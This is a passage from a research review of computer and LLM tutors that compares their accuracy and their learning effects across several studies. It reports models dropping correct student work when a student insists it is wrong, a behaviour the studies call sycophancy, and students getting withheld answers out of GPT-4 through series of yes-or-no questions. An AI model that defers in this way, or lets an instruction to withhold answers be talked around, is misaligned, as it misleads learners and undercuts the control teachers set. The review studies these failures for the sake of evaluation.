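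Later versions combined LSA with hand-written word patterns and gave rarer words more weight. Nye and colleagues report a reliability of 0.67 for the combined method, close to the 0.69 agreement between trained people. But the patterns took extra work to write, and reliability still varied between expectations.

### What a misreading does to the conversation

AutoTutor's statements about physics came from its script or a textbook, so a matching error could not produce a false law of motion. But it could make the tutor reply "Right" to a student who had just stated a misconception, which is a false statement about the student's work and may do much the same damage. It could also make the tutor correct a mistake the student hadn't made or keep asking for a point the student had already given, and long dialogues offer many chances for such errors.

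Why2-Atlas, a physics tutor from the University of Pittsburgh, also relied on authored dialogue. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) describes an exchange in which the program asked how the sizes of two forces compare. The student answered that the sizes were the same and the directions opposite. The program recognised only "same" and next asked about the directions. Some students seemed to notice that the program was ignoring part of what they wrote, and stopped elaborating.

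Students' questions were harder still to handle, because students could type anything and authors could anticipate only a few of their questions. AutoTutor could define some terms or display a textbook passage, but it covered little else beyond the prepared discussion. It often had to turn a question back to the student or admit that it had no answer. Students soon asked fewer questions.

The developers limited the harm in several ways. AutoTutor could give a neutral reply when a match was borderline. At the end of each problem, the physics version asked about a randomly chosen misconception, in case the matching had missed one. It then displayed the ideal answer, so every student who finished a problem saw a correct explanation even if the program had misjudged the conversation.

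### Conversation compared with reading

Nye and colleagues put AutoTutor's average advantage at about 0.8 SD over reading static material, such as a textbook, for the same length of time. But the advantage depends heavily on what students read. They also cite comparisons in which AutoTutor was only 0.22 SD better than reading the relevant sections of a book, and 0.07 SD better than reading the tutor's own script on the question.

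VanLehn and colleagues examined this more closely in seven physics experiments. In the first, 86 university students who had studied introductory physics each completed training with a human tutor, Why2-Atlas, AutoTutor or a set of short written lessons. They all worked on the same ten problems, wrote an explanation for each and saw the ideal answer at the end. The table gives their scores on a later multiple-choice test, adjusted for what they knew beforehand. Working time excludes waiting for the tutor to reply.

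| Training | Adjusted test score | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 77% | 120 minutes |
| Why2-Atlas | 78% | 160 minutes |
| AutoTutor | 76% | 183 minutes |
| Written lessons | 79% | 61 minutes |

The differences in score were not statistically significant. The computer tutors therefore matched experienced physics teachers, but so did fixed text, which took students about a third as long as AutoTutor. VanLehn and colleagues say the computer tutors took longer partly because they failed to recognise some correct statements and made students repeat them. In this experiment, these false rejections seem to have slowed students down without reducing what they learned.

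The written lessons were a demanding comparison because they addressed the likely flaws in each answer and students revised their explanations after reading. In the second experiment, students who used AutoTutor did significantly better than students who only read a textbook. In later experiments, dialogue had large benefits for students who had not taken college physics but were studying material written for those who had. When the material suited the students' level, dialogue had no reliable advantage over the written lessons. Dialogue probably helps most when students cannot follow the explanation on their own.

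### Nine weeks with a biology tutor

The Memphis group and its collaborators later built Guru, a high school biology tutor modelled on about 50 hours of sessions with ten expert human tutors. A session starts with a short lecture broken up by questions, after which the student writes a summary. Guru then uses diagrams and dialogue to cover the concepts missing from the summary. It scores answers to its questions with both a vector match and a keyword match that tolerates misspellings, and uses the higher score. This should reduce false rejections but may increase false acceptances. A false acceptance in the summary is especially harmful, because Guru treats that concept as understood and doesn't return to it.

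Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, report a trial from autumn 2011 with 34 tenth graders at an urban US high school. All the students had the same biology teacher. In each three-week cycle, they had one session of about 35 minutes with Guru and one with a human tutor, on topics their teacher had covered the week before. Two other topics in each cycle received only classroom teaching. Students took tests just before and after each session, and a delayed test in the third week. The average scores were:

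| Condition | Before | Just after | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru | 41% | 64% | 55% |
| Human tutor | 43% | 63% | 56% |
| Classroom only | 44% | 49% | 40% |

Students' scores rose by 0.71 SD from the first test to the second with Guru and by 0.66 SD with human tutors. By the delayed test, the gains had fallen to 0.36 and 0.39 SD. Compared with the classroom-only topics, Guru's advantage was 0.50 SD just after the session and 0.45 SD on the delayed test, and the human tutors' was 0.44 and 0.47 SD. Part of this advantage may come from an extra 35 minutes on the topic. The trial had no group that spent that time reading, and dialogue had shown no benefit over reading in the first physics experiment.

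Guru and the human tutors did not differ significantly on any of the tests, though a trial this small could easily miss a modest difference. The human tutors were biology undergraduates or recent graduates with one day of training as tutors, and they worked from Guru's list of concepts. Olney and colleagues had hoped to find that tutoring expertise adds something beyond subject knowledge, but they acknowledge that their results are equally consistent with subject knowledge mattering more.

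## ChatGPT tested on an algebra tutor's problems: how often free-form tutoring goes wrong

AutoTutor could misjudge a student's answer, but its explanations of physics came from a script or a textbook. A tutor that runs on ChatGPT also generates its explanations, so it can be wrong about the subject as well as the student. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in college algebra, using problems from the Apprentice Tutors, a web-based intelligent tutoring system for topics such as radicals, factoring and logarithmic equations.

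### Correct answers in faulty dialogues

The Apprentice Tutors software generated five problems of each of 22 types, with worked solutions. Gupta and colleagues gave these 110 problems to five ChatGPT models and used GPT-4 to compare the models' final answers with the software's. Human reviewers found 25 mistakes in GPT-4's marking, such as treating 2/4 and 0.5 as different answers. Overall, 85.5% of the models' final answers were correct.

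To test tutoring, evaluators posed as students and asked each model to guide them through 30 problems with questions and hints, without giving away the answer. Two reviewers read all 150 dialogues, and each counted a dialogue as fully correct only if none of the model's messages contained an error.

| Model | Correct answers to 110 problems | Correct final answers in 30 dialogues | Fully correct dialogues out of 30, by reviewer |
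|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85 | 27 | 14 and 16 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 25 | 13 and 15 |
| GPT-4o | 107 | 28 | 21 and 24 |
| o1-mini | 101 | 26 | 17 and 13 |
| o1-preview | 94 | 27 | 22 and 15 |

Only 56.6% of the dialogues were fully correct, although almost 89% reached the right final answer. About a third of dialogues therefore contained an error but still ended with the right answer. Even a 5.5% chance of error per message would be enough to put at least one error in 43% of dialogues, if each had ten messages from the model and errors were independent.

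GPT-4o did best on both tests, but the numbers are too small to rank the other models with much confidence. The two reviewers' totals for o1-preview differ by seven dialogues out of 30, and they must have disagreed about at least 18 dialogues across all five models. Gupta and colleagues conclude that newer models often did worse than older ones, but there are too few dialogues to support this well.

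The reviewers also listed patterns they noticed. In six cases the final answer was right although intermediate steps were wrong. In four, the model reached a wrong conclusion and rejected the student's correct answer. In three, it flagged correct intermediate steps as mistakes. Some of these false rejections concerned only the form of an expression, such as √4 instead of 2, or √3 + √4 instead of √4 + √3. An equivalence test like Heeren and Jeuring's would accept either form. The list is far from a full classification, since it contains only 13 cases of faulty mathematics or judgement, while about 65 dialogues had an error.

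Other faults had more to do with teaching. Evaluators could get the answer from a model by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. On some factoring problems, the models explained basic multiplication when the exercise called for a particular factoring method.

Even so, the reviewers rated 90% of the dialogues as high quality, though the threshold was fairly low. They scored each dialogue from 1 to 4 on clarity, feedback, support, problem-solving strategies and encouragement, and any total above 10 out of 20 passed. A dialogue rated "fair" on four criteria and "good" on the fifth would pass. A clear, encouraging dialogue could also pass with a false statement in it, so good teaching style is weak evidence of accuracy.

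### The tutor that scored 100%

Gupta and colleagues contrast these results with the "100%" accuracy of traditional intelligent tutors on the same problems. But the Apprentice Tutors supplied both the problems and the answer key, so they would score 100% even if some of their answers were wrong. Software that solves 22 familiar types of algebra problem probably makes very few mistakes, but this experiment didn't measure how many. Measuring that would require a second solver or a mathematician to check the key.

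The comparison also mixes units, since the 100% refers to final answers and the 56.6% to whole dialogues. A rule-based tutor can make mistakes during a session too, for instance by rejecting a valid step that its rules do not produce. To compare the two fairly, the evaluators would have had to pose as students in the Apprentice Tutors as well, try some unusual steps, and check every hint and verdict for errors.

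The tutor's score also applies only to problems it can generate, whereas ChatGPT will attempt any question. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, for problems inside its domain model, an intelligent tutoring system was probably safer to rely on for judging correctness than the ChatGPT models of 2023 and 2024.

### Hints for unfinished logic proofs

Formal logic allows a cleaner test, because a program can check whether any proposed step follows from earlier ones, including steps its programmers didn't anticipate. *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) used a logic tutor in which students derive a conclusion by applying one rule at a time. For example, a student can derive F from "I and F".

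Tithi and colleagues extracted 1,050 different partial proofs from the homework records of 30 students. DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate of four LLMs they had compared, then generated a hint for the next step in each. The tutor's logic checker marked a hint as wrong if the step did not follow, if the student had already taken it, or if it relied on a statement the student had not yet derived. By this standard, 75% of the hints were correct, and some of the others were useless but not false.

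Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 63.2% as the problems got harder, so the hints were least reliable where students were most likely to need them. Errors were especially common with rules that involve negation. On a four-point scale, human experts gave a sample of the explanations an average of 3.9 for consistency with the tutor's rules and the student's proof, but 2.2 for explaining why the step was a good idea and 1.7 for showing how it fitted into the larger proof.

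Tithi and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because those models were too expensive for classrooms at the time. A current model would very likely score higher. But the experiment shows that a tutor with a logic checker can identify a bad hint before a student sees it, whichever model wrote the hint.

### Feedback from a model that has the answers

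*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) tested whether giving the LLM the correct answer removes most of the risk, using an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich. Seventy students took a mock exam of 38 exercises on an online platform. For each exercise, the platform sent GPT-4 the question, the lecturers' solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer, and GPT-4 wrote the feedback.

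Of the 2,389 feedback messages, 167 (7%) contained at least one error, an average of 2.4 faulty messages per student. The researchers defined errors broadly, including wrong German words, which raises the count. But one researcher read all the messages and a second checked only those the first had flagged, so any errors the first missed were not counted.

GPT-4 erred in about 11% of its messages about wrong answers, compared with 2.6% of its messages about right ones. Confirming a right answer takes little more than agreeing with the supplied solution, but a student who is wrong needs an explanation, which the solution may not contain.

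An answer key can even cause correct answers to be rejected. In one exercise, students had to explain what a coefficient of 0.3021 meant in a regression that predicted holiday spending from household income. Ten students correctly wrote that people spend an average of 0.3021 euros more for each additional euro of income. The feedback marked this incorrect and gave the figure as 30 cents, probably because the lecturers' solution used cents.

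The errors also clustered by exercise. Thirteen exercises had none, and two had 64 between them. In one of the two, GPT-4 read the quartiles from an earlier table even though the exam had introduced a new one. In the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable for having children as the number of children. Each mistake affected more than 40% of the students, so a teacher who read five messages about each exercise beforehand would almost certainly have found both. Rarer errors would be much harder to catch this way.

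### Estimating what the student knows

A tutor also has to judge what a student has learned so far. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM with deep knowledge tracing at this task. Deep knowledge tracing does the same job as the method in Cognitive Tutors, but it replaces the slip, guess and learning rates with a small neural network trained on student records.

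The records came from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, and covered about 450,000 answers from nearly 8,000 students. Hooshyar and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the students and tested it on other students. The LLM was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It had to predict whether a student's next answer would be right from a list of the student's past exercises, with the skill and result for each. The researchers also tested a version they had trained further on the same records.

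| Method | Prediction score (AUC) | Estimates moved in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B with further training | 0.77 | 45% |

The prediction score is the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the share of updates that lowered the estimate of a skill after a right answer or raised it after a wrong one. The unmodified LLM did no better than chance on this second measure, and 41% is also high. With sensible slip and guess rates, Corbett and Anderson's formula never lowers an estimate after a right answer.

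A single small model is weak evidence about LLMs in general, and this one had little information, only a list of exercise numbers and skill names. Hooshyar and colleagues cite another study in which LLMs such as GPT-4 matched deep knowledge tracing on single predictions when given richer text. The difference in computation is harder to dismiss, since further training of the LLM took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while the small network trained in under a minute on much weaker hardware. Even if a larger LLM could match the small network's accuracy, there would be little reason to use one for this job.

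Hooshyar and colleagues also describe an experiment by Borchers and Shou, who took 75 real tutoring scenarios and removed one piece of context at a time. They found changes in the replies of three LLMs only when they removed the student's incorrect steps. A free-form tutor may therefore make little use of the student's history even when it has access to it.

### What current models still get wrong

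All the models in these experiments are now out of date, and the leading models of late 2026 solve school mathematics reliably. False statements can also be rare in practice. Reviewers of Google's LearnLM found a factual error in only about one message in 700. The remaining problems have more to do with judging a student's work than with finding the answer.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that support many roofs and bridges. Introductory engineering courses teach students to calculate the force in each bar. The researchers avoided the algebra experiment's answer-key problem by solving every truss problem with two independent methods and having a person review it.

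Each model first solved the problems. It then received a correct student solution and a message from the student insisting that the solution was wrong. The student claimed that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Solved the problem | Confirmed the student's correct work |
|---|---|---|
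| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Some models solve nearly every problem but still abandon a correct solution when a student objects. Apostolakis and colleagues found that, on problems a model had solved itself, it rejected the student's correct work in 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of cases. They interpret this as sycophancy, a tendency to defer to the user. But they did not test how often the models reject correct work when a student asks neutrally, so some of the rejections may have nothing to do with pressure. The student's story would also make many human tutors recheck the work.

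The models did much better when the student's work contained an error and the student simply asked whether it was correct. They recognised the work as wrong and named the faulty step in 90% to 100% of cases. Apostolakis and colleagues treat this as an upper bound. The solutions were neatly typed, each contained one of only two prepared mistakes, and the mistake was nearly always in step 1 or step 2. Nobody graded the explanations, so a model that named the right step for the wrong reason would still have counted as correct.

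*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which had to find the earliest error in worked solutions to school and competition problems. Both did much better on problems they could solve themselves, but still performed poorly on solutions that contained an error. To find the first error, a model has to follow someone else's reasoning line by line, which it doesn't need to do when it solves the problem its own way.

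Handwriting and diagrams make this harder. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 on 2,030 images of real students' handwritten and hand-drawn answers to school mathematics problems. The models struggled most with questions about whether the work was correct and what was wrong with it. They also described what was on the page less accurately when the student had made a mistake, by 6 to 10 percentage points compared with correct answers to the same problem.

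Messy handwriting does not explain this gap. One of the researchers neatly redrew 336 of the images, and all four models tested on them still did worse on the faulty work. Lucy and colleagues suggest that models tend to assume a correct solution. In one case, a student had drawn 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, and a model reported 9, the number in the correct solution. Between 29% and 35% of each model's wrong descriptions of faulty work matched what students with correct work had done. A tutor that makes this mistake will miss the error it should help correct. Older tutors avoided the problem by having students type each step.

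Inconsistency is a separate weakness, which most tests miss because each question is used only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

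These figures overstate how often a model would fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But a tutor answers similar questions for many students, so inconsistency affects some of them even when the tutor's average performance looks excellent. In the Munich exam, some students who gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question got an explanation of the concepts, while others got only a correction.

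A tutor also has to act on its diagnosis. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) describes more than 5,000 dialogues between five small open models, acting as tutors, and simulated students. It made almost no difference whether the tutor was told the student's actual misconception or a deliberately wrong one. The success rate depended heavily on the marking method. It was 42.1% under exact matching but 81.3% when an LLM judge calibrated against human ratings marked the same dialogues. Larger models may make better use of a diagnosis, and simulated students cannot show what real ones would learn.

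A tutor that correctly judges a student's work must still decide how to respond. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven older LLMs responded to the same student mistakes. The larger LLMs came close to the experts in overall quality. But the LLMs were generally less likely to press students to check an answer or explain their reasoning, and their responses were longer and more polite. Responses that pressed students tended to get higher quality ratings, while more polite responses tended to get lower ones.

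### Whether learners notice errors, and what the errors cost them

An error does less damage if the student notices it. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* describes a quasi-experiment (one without full random assignment) in which people studied online with a chatbot that sometimes made errors. Stevens News, which covers research at Stevens Institute of Technology, reports that participants who trusted the chatbot less were better at reporting its errors. Participants with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report them.

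The errors also reduced participants' performance on practice problems, especially among women and people who knew less about the subject. The larger drop among people who knew less is worrying because a tutor's users are still learning the material. However, worse performance on practice problems does not necessarily mean that people learned less.

A follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), attributes missed errors to excessive trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains. Confident, fluent wording encourages that trust. Errors also seem not to have troubled the students in Munich. Of those surveyed, 93% rated the feedback as useful, although it contained an average of more than two faulty messages per student. Student satisfaction is therefore a poor way to monitor accuracy.

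*When LLMs Hallucinate* describes a more direct test of learning. Students in a mathematics tutoring system received either no feedback or LLM-generated feedback that contained errors 0%, 50% or 100% of the time, and took tests before and after. Students whose feedback was always correct learned significantly more than those who had no feedback, but so did students whose feedback was always wrong. This last group also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than the students with no feedback, yet they rated their feedback as more useful than the students with error-free feedback did.

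This may be because constant errors prompted students to work things out for themselves. The paper reports no such advantage for students whose feedback was wrong half the time, perhaps because they could neither trust it nor safely ignore it. Students rated feedback with more errors as less accurate, and those who already knew more were better at recognising the errors.

This doesn't show that errors are harmless. Even the 50% condition is far worse than any tutor a school would use, and a student who sees one false statement among hundreds of true ones has much less reason to suspect it. An error that rare would also barely change a group's average score, even if it left a few students with a lasting misconception. Trials of whole tutors, such as those in Turkish schools and at Harvard, can show whether students benefit overall, but they are unlikely to detect this kind of harm.

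## GPT-4 in Turkish schools and a Harvard physics course: what students learned

In the autumn of 2023, researchers tested GPT-based tutors at a large high school in Turkey and in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Both teams put worked solutions in the tutor's prompt, the text an LLM receives before the conversation starts. This is probably the easiest way to make a free-form tutor more accurate, because it needs neither a domain model nor a checker. The Turkish students learned no more than classmates who practised with a textbook, while the Harvard students learned much more than they did in class. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two trials compared their tutors with very different things.

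### Three ways to practise mathematics

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the Turkish trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

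Only the practice period differed between classes:

- The control classes used their notes and textbook.
- The open chat classes used GPT-4 through an interface like ChatGPT's. The prompt contained the current problem and asked GPT-4 to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions.
- The hint tutor classes used the same interface, but the prompt also contained teachers' solutions, common mistakes and an instruction to give hints without revealing the full solution.

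One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The hint tutor's prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps to reach it: finding the slope of the original line (2/3), using the same slope for the new line, writing an equation through the given point and simplifying it. The teachers also described a likely mistake, reading the slope as 2 because 2 is the number in front of x, and how GPT-4 should respond. GPT-4 was supposed to ask what the student had done so far before giving any help.

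### Higher practice scores without higher exam scores

The table gives the control classes' average scores. For the other classes, it adds the estimated effect of GPT-4 to those averages. The estimates account for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions.

| Condition | Practice problems | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
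| Open chat | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chat and 127% higher with the hint tutor than in the control classes. On the exam, students who had used the open chat scored 17% lower than the control classes, a difference of 5.4 points, or about 0.19 SD. A simpler, preregistered comparison gives a difference of 3.5 points, or about 11%.

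The hint tutor's effect on the exam was close to zero. The margin of error runs from about 0.11 SD worse than the textbook to 0.08 SD better, so a benefit of 0.2 SD, like the one in the second year of the Cognitive Tutor trial, would probably have shown up. But students took the exam straight after practice, and the trial lasted only four sessions. The hint tutor might have helped students remember the material for longer, or helped more once they were used to the tutor.

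Students who had used the open chat didn't realize they had learned less, and those who had used the hint tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A school that monitored only practice scores and student opinion would have judged the hint tutor a great success.

### Were students misled, or did they copy?

The researchers tested GPT-4 on 57 practice problems, which included logic, probability and questions from university entrance exams. They gave it the open chat's prompt and asked "What is the answer?" ten times for each problem. GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic error in 8%.

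Students may therefore have scored lower on the exam because GPT-4's errors taught them false methods, or because they copied its answers and missed the practice. The hint tutor addressed both problems, because it had the correct solution but withheld it. The trial had no tutor that gave out correct solutions freely, and none that gave hints without having a solution, so exam scores alone cannot separate the two causes.

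Bastani and colleagues also examined how GPT-4's errors affected students. If false explanations had misled them, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT-4 usually got wrong. GPT-4's wrong methods sharply lowered practice scores but had no clear effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much, although high school students who read a solution carefully should find slips easier to catch than wrong methods. Both results suggest that many students copied the answers without working through them.

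The chat logs are consistent with this. In the first session, 38% of students' opening messages to the open chat repeated the question, and another 29% asked for the answer. These were still the two most common openings in the fourth session. By then, students with the hint tutor most often opened with their own attempt at an answer (24%) or a request for help (22%). They also spent 13% longer in conversation.

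Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the open chat as a "crutch", and that this did more harm than the chat's errors. The conclusion is plausible but firmer than their statistics support. Their estimates imply that an error-free open chat would still have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the full drop. That figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and the estimated effect of the errors is also imprecise. The chat logs show how differently students behaved with the two tutors, but they don't measure how much that behaviour changed exam scores.

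A later paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), comes close to testing one of the missing tutors. GPT-5 was given the solution to every problem and could reveal the answer to anyone who asked. In the second and better-controlled trial, 585 US adults practised fractions with or without this assistant, then solved three problems alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, and the others solved 77%. The difference is 0.20 SD, almost the same as in Turkey, even though this assistant always had the correct solution.

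| | Gives answers on request | Gives hints and withholds answers |
|---|---|---|
| No solution in the prompt | Turkish open chat: −0.19 SD | Neither study tested this |
| Correct solution in the prompt | GPT-5 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues: −0.20 SD | Turkish hint tutor: −0.01 SD |

The two negative effects are similar in size partly by chance. The adults in the fractions experiment spent about 15 minutes on it and were paid the same regardless of their performance, while the Turkish students were working for grades. Still, the experiment shows that the loss occurs even with correct answers when learners can get them just by asking.

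How people used the assistant also mattered. Of those with access to GPT-5, the 61% who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had practised without the assistant. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because people chose how to use the assistant, but the groups had similar scores beforehand. Together, the two studies suggest that withholding answers protected the Turkish students more than the accuracy of the hints did.

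### Two physics lessons at Harvard

The Harvard trial, reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), compared an AI tutor with classes in which students worked on physics together under an instructor's guidance. Students usually learn more in such classes than in lectures, so this was a demanding comparison.

The participants were 194 students in a physics course for life sciences majors. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) explains that each student had two lessons in consecutive weeks, one in class and one at home with the AI tutor. One group started in class and the other at home, then they swapped. Because every student had both kinds of lesson, differences in ability between the groups largely cancel out.

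Before the trial, the instructors wrote step-by-step solutions for the tutor's prompts and refined the prompts. The underlying GPT model therefore already had the solutions and mainly had to discuss them with the student.

Students took a test before and after each lesson. In the preliminary results, they averaged 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. Their gains with the AI tutor were about twice as large, which implies an average starting score of about 2.8. The published paper confirms that students learned significantly more with the tutor and adds that they took less time. They also reported feeling more engaged and motivated.

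It is hard to say how much of this impressive result came from the conversation with the AI. Students at home worked alone and at their own pace, while students in class had to move with the group. On average, the students at home spent less time with the tutor than the others spent in class, so extra study time cannot explain the overall gain, but those who struggled could take longer. The researchers credit both personalised feedback and self-pacing.

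A group that studied the same prepared solutions at home without a chatbot would have helped separate these effects. Short written lessons had matched the tutors in the first AutoTutor physics experiment, and good written explanations read at students' own speed might account for much of the Harvard gain too.

The trial also covered only two lessons at a highly selective university, in a course taught by one of the researchers. Students took the tests right after the lessons, and gains measured that soon often fade, as they did with the biology tutor Guru.

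These differences explain much of the apparent conflict with the Turkish result. The Harvard tutor replaced a class, and students used it to learn new material. The Turkish hint tutor came after a teacher's review of a familiar topic, and the control classes had the same review and the same problems. It could improve scores only by making practice more effective than working with a textbook, which is a smaller opportunity. (Later trials that add an LLM to existing practice software face a similar limit.)

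### General chatbots that helped students learn

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from a World Bank programme in Nigeria, even though it used a general chatbot that was not given solutions. The programme ran twelve after-school English sessions for students aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City. The students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Each session began with a prepared prompt that asked Copilot to act as a tutor instead of just giving answers. The pairs then chatted with it freely while a teacher walked around the room and kept them on task.

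After six weeks, students took a pencil-and-paper test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The programme raised English scores by 0.24 SD and overall scores by 0.31 SD. It also raised scores on the schools' regular English exam by 0.21 SD. That exam is probably the better evidence, since the schools ran it independently and it covered much more than the sessions did.

De Simone and colleagues equate the test gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. But an effect of 0.24 SD is modest for a tutoring experiment, so the large equivalent in years is due at least as much to how little students there learn in an ordinary year as to the chatbot.

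The trial's main weakness is that the control group received no extra sessions, while students in the programme could attend up to 18 hours of additional English practice supervised by a teacher. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with a teacher explains the result, because tutoring in large groups usually has small effects. But they also call for trials that separate the effect of the extra time from that of the chatbot. Until there is such a trial, we won't know how much Copilot contributed.

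Only 64% of students offered the programme and 50% of the control group took the final test, so the two groups who took it may not be comparable. The effects stayed positive when the researchers adjusted for this, but leaving out the largest school cut the effect on the whole test from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

The Nigerian programme therefore shows that a general chatbot can be part of a useful course, but it doesn't contradict the Turkish result. Copilot had instructions to act as a tutor, and teachers could step in when students used it badly. English lessons may also have suited GPT-4 better than the Turkish mathematics problems, about half of which it got wrong.

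An experiment at Middlebury, a US liberal arts college, is a stronger counterexample because both groups had the same amount of time. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, without a tutoring prompt or restrictions. The other could use only traditional sources, including the web. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students with access to AI scored 7.2 points (0.28 SD) higher. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead.

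The task probably explains why unrestricted access helped here and did harm in Turkey. Students can copy the answer to an equation without learning anything, but if they know nothing about gene editing, they first need an explanation. Explaining concepts was the most common use of AI in the experiment. Contractor and Reyes classified only 9% of AI users as having it do the work for them. Those students wrote better essays than the control group in the first session but had no such advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

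### What a solution in the prompt guarantees

Including the solution in the LLM's prompt makes a correct reply much more likely, but no separate program checks the reply against the solution before the student sees it. Bastani and colleagues write that the supplied solutions ensured correct feedback. They measured accuracy only for the open chat, however, so the hint tutor's error rate is unknown. In the Munich statistics exam, 7% of GPT-4's messages contained an error even though it had the lecturers' solutions.

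A stored solution also doesn't settle whether a student's own work is right. In the problem about parallel lines, a student might write y = (2/3)x + 13/3, which is the same line as 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The prompt listed this form and asked GPT-4 to accept any equivalent answer, but GPT-4 still had to determine whether forms the teachers had not listed were equivalent. A domain model could check any of them by calculation. Students can also ask why parallel lines have equal slopes, or try a method the solution doesn't use, and the LLM then has to go beyond the stored solution.

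The teachers' material can contain mistakes too. The sample prompt for the parallel-lines problem describes the lesson as one on conditional propositions, a topic in logic, apparently because someone reused the text from another lesson. This error was probably harmless, but a mistake in a solution could mislead every student who worked on the problem.

The method takes little work to set up. For each problem, teachers write a solution and a few likely mistakes in ordinary language, with no rules to program. But the LLM itself has to check students' work against the solution, whereas SQL-Tutor uses constraints for this. The protection also covers only problems that somebody has prepared.

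Better models have made supplied solutions less important for standard material. *StudentBench* (2026) compared human tutors with current AI tutors built from little more than two prompts, one for planning lessons and creating problems and one for teaching. Students made equivalent gains with both on material for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Solutions are still useful when the right answer depends on local choices, such as the notation a course requires or how much working earns full marks. They may also help a model that gets the right answer but tends to back down when a student objects, though neither the Turkish nor the Harvard trial tested this.

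The LLM may not follow the instruction to withhold answers, just as it may not follow the supplied solution. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4 "typically" refused to reveal the answer, but a determined student could probably extract it with yes-or-no questions, as evaluators did in the algebra tests of ChatGPT. The Turkish results suggest that most students extracted answers too rarely to lower their exam scores, but those results come from four supervised sessions in which students could access nothing else on the laptops. At home, a student who dislikes the hints can open an ordinary chatbot instead.

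## LearnLM at Eedi: generated messages reviewed before students see them

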